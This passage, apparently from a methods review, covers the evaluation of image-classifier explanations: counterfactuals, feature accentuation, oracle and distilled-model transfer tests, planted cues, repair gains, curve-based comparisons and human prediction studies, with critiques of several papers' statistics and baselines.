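An image can achieve this by being more typical than a real photograph. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and a pattern unique to that photograph, and the shared pattern accounts for 40% of the variance. Two photographs then correlate at 0.40. Strengthening only the shared pattern in one of them has the following effect.

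| Strength of the shared pattern | Correlation with other photographs | Correlation with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the seed itself) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Shared pattern only | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The super-natural score is therefore real, but it does not show that the image explains its seed. *Feature Accentuation* found the same trade-off. A larger λ kept the activations closer to the seed's, and the images with the best class scores partly followed paths found in other photographs. If the network recognised this particular iguana by an unusual cue, a path typical of iguanas could hide that cue.

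The experiment also covers only the easiest case, in which the photograph already belongs to the target class. It does not test whether a photograph of an iguana accentuated towards "school bus" follows a natural path, which matters for misclassified photographs and counterfactuals.

Some regularisers also raise path similarity by construction. The accentuation penalty keeps an early layer's activations close to those of a real photograph, so a good score in nearby layers is partly due to the penalty itself. This applies even more to VITAL, in which Görgün and colleagues optimise an image to reproduce the activation statistics of real photographs. For such methods, path similarity is more informative in layers that the objective does not include.

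Correlation also ignores overall strength, so if every activation doubles, the correlation with the original stays at 1. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which looks for unnatural processing in heatmap tests, therefore measures the squared difference between activations as well as the similarity of their direction. It also checks which features support the output and whether the method can produce the target class from an entirely black image.

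### Trying the image on another network

Many adversarial patterns depend on the exact weights of one network, whereas most competent classifiers should recognise a real smile. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) therefore trained a second classifier, the oracle. Their oracle score is the share of counterfactuals that the oracle and the model under study assign to the same class. Väth and colleagues used a committee of classifiers as the oracle and called it a "cheap though not perfect proxy" for human judgement.

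The score depends heavily on the oracle. When Hvilshøj and colleagues retrained the oracle on pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of −0.5 to 0.5, the score for one method's handwritten digits fell from 73% to 48%, although the counterfactuals were the same. They also warn that an attack on the model may work on the oracle too. In their test with faces and make-up, a plain gradient method made small, unrealistic changes and still scored 83%, not far below the 90% scored by a method based on a generative model.

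An oracle score can also penalise a faithful image. Suppose a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, but the oracle does not. A counterfactual that removes the tag shows what the classifier responds to, but it changes only the classifier's decision and not the oracle's, so the score counts the image as a failure.

In 2025, Bender and colleagues reduced this problem by testing on a distilled model, a new network trained to imitate the outputs of the original one. It starts from different random weights, so it should reproduce the original's reliance on the tag but not its accidental weaknesses. The non-adversarial rate is

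flips that also occur in the distilled model / all flips in the original model.

Models that predict a number, such as a person's age, have no decision to flip. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) measured how much the model's predictions for altered faces differed, on average, from an oracle's predictions for the same faces. With ages scaled from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.260 for a version of ACE that edits pixels and 0.184 for a method that edits a compressed code of the face. The second method's changes therefore transferred better to the oracle, but the method also changed more of the face, so it ranked below the ACE version on closeness to the original.

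Ha and Bender retrained only the last layer of the model but every layer of the oracle, to keep the oracle independent. Shared layers could make both vulnerable to the same adversarial changes. They do not report how much the model and the oracle disagree on unaltered faces, so part of the 0.184 may be ordinary disagreement.

### Planting a cue

Transfer shows that a change affects more than one network, but it doesn't show that the change corresponds to the cue the model relies on. To check this, researchers need a model whose cue they know. Hvilshøj and colleagues gave handwritten digits random labels and marked each label by colouring a few pixels in the top left corner. A faithful counterfactual should change the marker and leave the digit unchanged. The method based on a generative model did so, while two gradient methods also altered the digit. The comparison is not entirely fair, because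 the generative method explained a different kind of network from the other two.

Bender and colleagues built harder tests. In one, they added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it usually accompanied one answer to "smiling or not". In another, called Square, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the background brightness usually predicted the answer. They introduced the dominant rate to check whether counterfactuals mainly change the feature the model relies on most. If the classifier follows the background in 80% of the images where the two features conflict, but the background is the main change in only 60% of the counterfactuals, the dominant rate is 60/80 = 75%.

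These results for the copyright tag compare SCE, the paper's own method, with ACE, DiME and FastDiME (a faster variant of DiME). The gain in the last column measures how much the counterfactuals helped to repair the classifier.

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
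| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 69.6% |

DiME's flip rate was nearly as high as SCE's, but only 12.4% of its flips transferred, which leaves about 11 useful flips per 100 attempts. On a smile classifier without the tag, 91% of DiME's flips transferred, so a good result on an ordinary benchmark did not predict success with a planted cue. The dominant rate was a poor guide to repair, since FastDiME had the highest rate and one of the lowest gains.

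SCE's lead was smaller when a vision transformer replaced the convolutional network in the tag test. Its flip rate fell to 66.5%, its non-adversarial rate to 63.9% and its gain to 30.9%, though it still had the highest non-adversarial rate and gain of the four methods. Without the tag, ACE did better than SCE on both flips (99% against 81%) and transfer (98% against 92.6%).

A non-adversarial rate means little when few images flip. On Square, ACE scored 100%, but it had flipped only 3.4% of the decisions.

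To find out what each part of SCE contributes, Bender and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and repeated the Square test.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| No diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 32.8% |
| No limits on the extent of change | 100.0% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 68.7% |
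| No smoothed copy of the classifier | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No forced variety between images | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

The third row shows that a closeness term can improve faithfulness. To limit how much the image changes, SCE applies an ℓ1 penalty and restores parts of the seed at every step. Without these limits, nearly as many flips transferred, but the dominant rate fell from 103.9% to 25.8%, so the changes no longer centred on the feature that mattered most. Neither the flip rate nor the non-adversarial rate reveals this. Only four properties vary in the Square dataset, however, so the effect may be smaller in photographs.

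### Whether the transfer test favours SCE

SCE searches on a smoother, distilled copy of the classifier and stops when the original classifier's decision changes. The non-adversarial rate is then computed by testing the resulting images on another distilled copy. SCE's images have therefore already worked on two networks before this test, whereas ACE and DiME search on the original alone.

This gives SCE an advantage that is only partly unfair. The test copy starts from different random weights, so a pattern that exploits only the search copy should fail on it. The test is also meant to reward methods that find changes several networks respond to. But both copies learned from the same classifier, so any weakness that distillation tends to reproduce would help SCE on both.

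The ablation can't settle this, because SCE hardly flips any decisions without its smoothed copy. A better comparison would give ACE and DiME the same copy to search on, or test all the methods on undistilled networks. The repair results are more independent evidence because they don't depend on a distilled model's decisions, and SCE had the largest gain on every dataset in the 2025 benchmark that included a repair test.

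### Repairing the classifier

The repair test treats an explanation as good if someone can use it to correct the model. It has three steps:

1. Make counterfactuals for images on which the classifier is right.
2. Let a simulated user, who knows the true features, sort the successful ones. If the real feature changed, such as the smile, discard the image. If only something irrelevant changed, such as the tag, add the image to the training data with its original label.
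3. Retrain the classifier and test it on images in which the cue no longer goes with the answer.

A smiling face that has lost its tag thus enters the training data as "smiling", which teaches the classifier to ignore the tag. The gain is the share of the original errors that the repair removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before)/(1 − accuracy before).

If accuracy rises from 60% to 84%, the gain is 24/40 = 60%.

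A high gain shows that at least some of the images exposed the cue, but not that a typical image did. In 2025, Bender and colleagues reported a gain of 9.3% for DiME on Square, where about 9% of its attempts produced a flip that transferred. In a 2026 rerun, such flips were about as rare, at 8% of images, but the gain was 69.1%. The test protocol had changed between the two runs, and a few good images may be enough to produce a high gain on such a simple dataset. The gain also depends on the simulated user, which never misreads an image, whereas a real person might overlook a faint change.

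### Patterns that fool every network

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe the rerun in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They no longer report closeness or realism scores such as ℓp distances, LPIPS and FID. They argue that FID is computed over a whole set of images instead of a single explanation, and that distances favour edits that scatter many small changes over a picture and are uninformative to the user. Instead, they measure transfer, the gain from repair and the number of meaningful attributes that change. They also replace the dominant rate with a score that treats overshooting as an error, so the 103.9% in the ablation would become 1/1.039 = 96.2%.

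They concede, however, that some adversarial patterns fool every model trained on the same data, so transfer tests miss them. Such a pattern changes the predictions of both the original and distilled classifiers, so it gets a perfect non-adversarial rate even though it means nothing to a person. If it also fools the oracle that identifies attributes, the other scores improve as well. They argue that only the gain is unaffected, because the classifier learns nothing from a meaningless edit. This claim is slightly too strong, because adding adversarial images to the training data with their original labels is a mild form of adversarial training. That does change a network, though it is unlikely to remove one particular cue.

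Their own results suggest that the blind spot matters. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair on photographs in which the person's sex predicted the label 98% of the time. They compared SCE with a new method, DiDAE, which shifts an image's representation in a pretrained network along one chosen direction and uses a diffusion model to turn the result into a picture. SCE produced transferable flips for 96.5% of the photographs and DiDAE for only 58.9%. But many of SCE's flips came from mask-like shapes and textures painted onto the faces, and its gain was lower, at 23.4% against 35.5% for DiDAE.

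The comparison has weaknesses. SCE's figures come from a single run, and DiDAE's developers judged the pictures. Bender and colleagues also acknowledge that the oracle for faces was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's directions, which favours DiDAE on several scores. The gain does not have this bias, but the ranking by gain varies, with SCE ahead on Square (90.6% against 77.0%). The 2026 paper shows every method's results for 16 randomly drawn faces, including the failures, so that readers can judge for themselves.

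Closeness scores are still worth keeping because a very large distance is a useful warning, although a small one should not count in a method's favour by itself. In the test with faces, the oracle records only hair colour and sex. A method that replaced a dark-haired woman with a photograph of a different, blond woman would change one attribute and flip both classifiers, so it would score very well on transfer and sparsity. A pixel distance or a face-similarity score would reveal the replacement.

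### Testing the cue directly

The surest way to check a cue is to measure its effect on ordinary photographs, as Boreiko and colleagues did when they added watermarks to unrelated pictures. In another example, from the 2026 paper on DiDAE, researchers trained a classifier on pictures of fireboats spraying water and lifeboats not spraying water, then ranked 6,144 possible directions of change. They counted a flip only if the real classifier changed its decision on the finished picture and the picture had changed along the intended direction.

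The water jet ranked first, with 92 of its 444 predicted flips confirmed. Another direction had 309 predicted flips, but only 4 were confirmed. Repairing the classifier raised its accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on photographs with one. The improvement was largest where reliance on the jet would have caused errors, which is better evidence of that reliance than an overall gain would be.

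Ha and Bender tested a cue they had not planted. Their counterfactuals often added glasses to a young face to raise the age model's prediction. They used a separate image editor to add glasses to several people in the original photographs, and the predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. The editor redrew the area around the eyes, so it may also have altered the skin there. Photographing the same people with and without glasses would rule that out.

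## Comparing explanation methods fairly

Papers on optimised images often compare methods in a table with one row of scores per method. One row per method isn't enough to rank them, because every method has a setting that determines how much it edits the image. Editing more usually changes the model's output more but also takes the image further from the seed, so the scores depend on the setting as well as the method.

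Suppose two methods are each run at three strengths. COUT is higher when the largest changes move the decision early. FID here measures how far the edited images are from their seeds.

| Strength | Method A: FID | Method A: COUT | Method B: FID | Method B: COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Medium | 20 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Strong | 30 | 0.65 | 30 | 0.55 |

A paper that ran A at full strength and B at its weakest would report a large lead for A, 0.65 against 0.35. Reversing the settings would give B the lead, 0.55 against 0.20. At equal FID, B is better for small edits and A for large ones.

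### Comparing whole curves

The remedy is to compare the methods over their whole range of strengths:

1. Give every method the same model, seed images and target classes.
2. Identify the setting that controls the size of each method's edits, such as λ, the budget ε or the amount of noise.
3. Run each method at several values, from almost no change to clearly too much.
4. At each value, average the change in output and the closeness over all the images, and plot the two averages as one point.
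5. Join each method's points into a curve and compare the curves at equal closeness.

If one method's curve is higher throughout, that method is better on these two measures. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how large an edit the user will accept.

With more than two measures, one method dominates another if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. *What Makes a 3D Scene Editable?* (2026), a benchmark of programs that edit three-dimensional scenes, notes that dominance holds however a reader weights the measures. How to rank the methods that no other method dominates depends on the application. A tiny difference can determine whether a method is dominated. One method in that benchmark was not dominated only because it scored 0.82 instead of 0.80 for keeping its edits local.

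Sweeping λ suits this procedure because, with exact optimisation, every positive λ selects an image that no other image dominates. *Bridging the Manifold Gap* (2026) proves this for a set of candidate edits, using essentially the same argument that links the penalty form to the budget form.

A sweep of λ can still miss part of the curve. Suppose three images have distances of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 0.4 and 1. The middle image beats the first only if λ is below 0.4, and it beats the last only if λ is above 0.6. No λ meets both conditions, so the sweep never selects the middle image, although a distance budget of 1 would. The proof also covers only the score and distance in the objective, so another image may still dominate the selected one on COUT and FID.

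The sweep should be wide enough to show where a method stops improving. *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (2025) compares editing methods over a range of strengths and finds that too high a strength made the older methods lower the score they were meant to raise. Testing them only at a high strength would have made them look worse than they are. The paper also varies the amount of computation to check that its own method does not score better only because it runs for longer.

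A fair comparison should also show failed attempts. *ExDBSCAN* (2026), which explains how a program groups data, plots only successful explanations, so methods that often fail have visibly shorter curves. Averaging distance over the successes alone would hide those failures. The opposite mistake is to reward a method for doing little. In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), an editing method called Prompt-to-Prompt preserved more of the original pictures than its rivals but completed fewer of the requested edits.

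Someone who needs a single setting can look for the bend in the curve, beyond which further editing brings much smaller gains. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) recommends this after sweeping the weights on flip rate and distance. The choice is partly subjective, because stretching either axis can move the apparent bend.

The conclusions a curve can support also depend on the measures plotted. Bender and colleagues argue that an ugly counterfactual that correctly reveals the features a model uses is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't. A plot of COUT against FID could rank the beautiful one higher. Where a test of faithfulness is available, such as the share of flips that transfer to a distilled model, it is worth plotting as a separate curve.

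### Counter-DECEIVR's comparison

Ntrougkas and colleagues compared curves when they tested Counter-DECEIVR, their method for explaining deepfake detectors. They swept the strength of their method and of four others: DISC, ACE, DiME and a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on deepfakes. They used two detectors, one based on EfficientNet and the other on a Swin transformer, and two collections of manipulated faces, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. From each collection they sampled 400 fakes and kept those the detector classified correctly.

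Counter-DECEIVR's curve of COUT against FID was above the others throughout the plotted range, although DISC came close at low FID on Celeb-DF with the EfficientNet detector. For their results table, Ntrougkas and colleagues took the point with the highest COUT on each curve, provided that its FID was between 10 and 30. These are the results for FaceForensics++ and the EfficientNet detector.

| Method | Flip rate | COUT | FID | LPIPS | SSIM |
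|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | 100% | 0.189 | 14.34 | 0.018 | 0.963 |
| ACE | 55.0% | −0.095 | 27.96 | 0.033 | 0.960 |
| Stable Diffusion | 98.3% | 0.437 | 18.73 | 0.053 | 0.913 |
| Counter-DECEIVR | 99.8% | 0.815 | 18.65 | 0.036 | 0.963 |

The comparison with Stable Diffusion is convincing because the two FIDs are almost equal and Counter-DECEIVR is better in every column. DISC has a better FID, LPIPS and flip rate than Counter-DECEIVR and is worse only on COUT, so neither row dominates the other. The curves are enough to decide between the two methods on COUT and FID, but the paper plots none for LPIPS.

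Ntrougkas and colleagues chose the FID window of 20 ± 10 because they found that edits in this range were visible but kept the person recognisable. The aim is sensible, but the window is wide enough that one method's FID can be three times another's. On Celeb-DF with the EfficientNet detector, the selected points were 0.457 at an FID of 12.49 for DISC, 0.607 at 20.37 for Counter-DECEIVR and 0.298 at 27.45 for Stable Diffusion. These points aren't matched on FID, and the table alone would not show how DISC performs at an FID of 20. It would be fairer to compare the methods at an FID of exactly 20, where their curves extend that far.

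Picking the highest COUT also favours methods with more settings in the window, because each extra setting is another chance of a lucky result. Choosing the setting on half of the images and reporting the score on the other half would avoid this. The effect is probably too small to explain the gap between 0.815 and 0.437. It could matter for FaceForensics++ with the Swin detector, where Counter-DECEIVR scored 0.754 at an FID of 20.75 and Stable Diffusion scored 0.729 at 19.37. The paper gives no margins of error, so that result is best treated as a tie.

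The baselines are a more serious weakness. Nobody had released code for DISC or the Stable Diffusion method, so Ntrougkas and colleagues wrote their own versions from the published descriptions. They also trained Stable Diffusion with one detector instead of the original group, so that its images would explain that detector alone. They could not get DISC to work reliably with the Swin detector. They left DiME out of the table because none of its settings produced an FID below 50, though its curve appears in the plot.

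ACE and DiME needed diffusion models trained on deepfake data, which Ntrougkas and colleagues also supplied. ACE flipped only 50% to 65% of decisions across the four combinations of detector and dataset, compared with more than 99% in its developers' own tests on smiles. Deepfake detectors may be harder to explain this way, but poor tuning could also produce a gap this large, since DiME's flip rate on larger face photographs more than doubled after researchers adjusted the method. ACE's four flip rates are also all exact multiples of 5%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence with nearly 400 images per run. The paper states that every method used the same images, so the reason is unclear.

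Even with perfect baselines, the comparison would not separate the effects of each method's components. Counter-DECEIVR uses FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a mask that confines its edits. Its COUT fell to 0.617 without the mask, so the mask accounts for about half of its lead over Stable Diffusion. Giving Stable Diffusion the same mask would show how much of the lead comes from how Counter-DECEIVR guides its generator.

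### Testing whether people can predict the model

Curves of this kind cannot compare an accentuated image with a heatmap or a set of photographs. A photograph of another scene may explain a unit well, but its distance from the seed is not meaningful. All these explanations are meant to help people understand the model, so researchers compare them by testing whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the model does with new images.

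The correct answer in such a test is the model's output, even when the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classifiers, counts a prediction as successful if the participant chooses the same species as the model, even if the model misidentified the bird. The instructions in *VisionLogic* (2025) tell participants to focus on the AI's behaviour and not on what they think is correct. If answers were scored against the true species, someone who knows birds could score well without learning anything about the model.

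In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of units in InceptionV1. They showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. The example images were feature visualisations in one condition and real photographs in another. With nine examples of each kind, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with the visualisations and 92% with the photographs. Without examples, they did little better than chance.

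The photographs also led to faster and more confident answers. In a second experiment with 23 participants, photographs still had the advantage, 73% to 65%, when people saw only one strongly activating example. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. The task was deliberately easy, since the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range of activations.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a task that should have suited visualisations better. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that it isolates the cause of a unit's response, which should help people predict how the response changes when part of an image is hidden. The researchers therefore took two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each with a square patch, and asked participants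 which copy would activate the unit more. There were five groups of 50 participants.

People who had seen visualisations were right 67% or 68% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 66% to 67% for those who had seen photographs or other kinds of example. The group that saw no examples still reached 60%, so some answers could be guessed from the covered pictures alone. Visualisations helped, but no more than photographs did. This may be because networks process visualisations differently from photographs, an explanation that Geirhos and colleagues support with their tests of path similarity.

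### The test of feature accentuation

*Feature Accentuation* designed its test for a case where ordinary photographs might fail. A unit can respond to several different things, so its most activating photograph may not explain why it responds to another image. For each of 50 units in one layer of InceptionV1, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They found the image crop that activated the unit most and used it as the dataset example.
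2. From the 1,000 highest activations, they chose the crop whose activations in that layer differed most from the dataset example's. This was the target, the image to explain.
3. They accentuated the target for the unit, using λ = 0.1.
4. They chose two further crops that the layer represented as about equally similar to the target, one of which activated the unit strongly and the other not at all.
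5. They asked participants which of these two crops would activate the unit.

One group saw the accentuation, another saw the dataset example, and a control group saw no explanation. The paper reports 298 participants, although its group sizes of 98, 97 and 98 add up to 293.

| Explanation | Average accuracy | Standard error | Units on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
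| Dataset example | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The paper concludes that accentuations work better on average and reports p = 0.021, but that p-value doesn't fit the standard errors. If each average had a standard error of about 5 points, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 7. The lead of 2.5 points over dataset examples would then give a p-value of about 0.7, and the lead of 8.1 points over no explanation would give about 0.25.

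The printed standard errors are probably too large. They equal √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of people in the group. This formula is correct only if each person answered one question. If everyone answered all 50 questions, each group gave nearly 5,000 answers, and the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points. The lead over dataset examples would then have a p-value of about 0.01, close to the reported value.

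The paper does not state which groups it compared, and it describes the result as an average across features. Comparing accentuation with no explanation could also give 0.021 if accuracy typically varied by about 17 points from unit to unit. In that case, the test would show only that accentuations are better than no explanation.

The results for individual units do little to support an advantage over photographs. Accentuation was best on 22 units and the dataset example on 14, a split at least as uneven as chance would produce about one time in four. Having no explanation was best on 17 units, more than the dataset example managed. (The counts add up to 53, presumably because of ties.)

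The choice of dataset example also favoured accentuation. The researchers picked targets that differed from the unit's top photograph, then showed one group that photograph as the explanation. This is a fair test of whether a single top photograph explains unusual responses, and it seems that it barely does. Several highly activating photographs that resemble the target would be a stronger comparison. Borowski and colleagues had shown nine examples in their main condition, and accuracy with photographs was much higher with nine than with one.

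| Test | No explanation | Photographs | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, nine examples of each kind | Near 50% | 92% | 82% |
| Borowski and colleagues, one example | Not tested | 73% | 65% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 60% | 66–67% | 67–68% |
| *Feature Accentuation* | 50.3% | 55.9% | 58.4% |

Accuracies can't be compared across rows because the tasks differ in difficulty. The optimised images in the first three rows started from noise, so these tests don't contradict the result for accentuation. But accentuations still have to meet the standard these tests set, which is to help people more than a good selection of photographs does.

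### Human tests from 2025 and 2026

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, their method of matching activations to those of real photographs, by asking 42 people which of two partly covered images would activate a unit more. For nine units inside a ResNet50, accuracy was 95.2% with VITAL images, 88.9% with MACO images and 87.3% with Fourier images. These percentages are consistent with 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, which would put VITAL eight answers ahead of MACO. The report includes neither a group that saw photographs nor a group that saw no explanation. Much of the 95.2% could therefore come from easy questions, and the result does not show that VITAL images are more useful than the photographs used to make them.

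Even a control group may not reveal every shortcut. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give little information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Evidently, they could rule out one photograph because it resembled the weakly activating examples.

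Correcting for this shortcut reversed a published ranking. The ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand than the transformer, scoring 83% against 80%. But the transformer scored about 27 points above its own baseline, compared with about 23 for the ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues therefore dropped the choice between two images. They showed people a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps for a feature, then asked them either to click where the feature would appear in a new photograph or to describe it in words. A click scores 0.5 if the heatmap's value there equals the picture's average, and more if it is higher. For example, if the average is at the 80th percentile of the heatmap, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. Random clicks average 0.35 in this example rather than 0.5, so scores are not perfectly comparable between compact and diffuse features.

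The study collected about 13,400 usable responses from 377 people, far more than most tests of this kind. It compares six vision models rather than kinds of explanation, because everyone saw the optimised image, the photographs and the heatmaps together. It also shows that asking people how well they understand an explanation is not enough, since participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a large vision model, but clicked least accurately for it and agreed least about what its features were. Confidence is more informative within a single method. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, people rated their confidence at 2.95 out of 4 when they identified the bird correctly and 2.32 when they did not.

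Ratings of clarity have the same limitation, including those that favoured ℓ1.5 distances and EnergyDPS. Automatic scores can't replace people's judgements either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Seven common measures, including distance and agreement with a second classifier, mostly correlated only weakly with the ratings, and combining them did not reliably help. The explanations were tables of data, and the study was only large enough to detect strong correlations reliably, but a good substitute for human judgement should have correlated strongly with the ratings.

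Prediction tests remain slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people took an average of 25 minutes to study and predict two features. Language models could answer far more questions, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can predict the model's output without using the explanation.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

For methods that edit a seed image:

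- Fix the model, seed images and target classes in advance, and report how many images each method received.
- Check that each baseline reproduces its published results before applying it to new data, and spend as much effort tuning it as the new method.
- Choose settings on one set of images and report results on another.
- Sweep every method's strength and publish the whole curve, with the flip rate at each point.
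- For a single table, compare methods at the same distance instead of anywhere within a wide window.
- Give all methods the same generator and mask where possible, or measure what each part contributes.
- Repeat the comparison with a second measure of closeness and a test of faithfulness.
- Estimate the uncertainty by recomputing the curves on random resamples of the images.

For tests with people:

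- Score answers against the model's output.
- Include a group with no explanation and a group with well-chosen photographs, and show equal numbers of images.
- Run a control with uninformative examples to detect shortcuts.
- Test many units, and account for differences between units as well as between people.
- State which groups each p-value compares.
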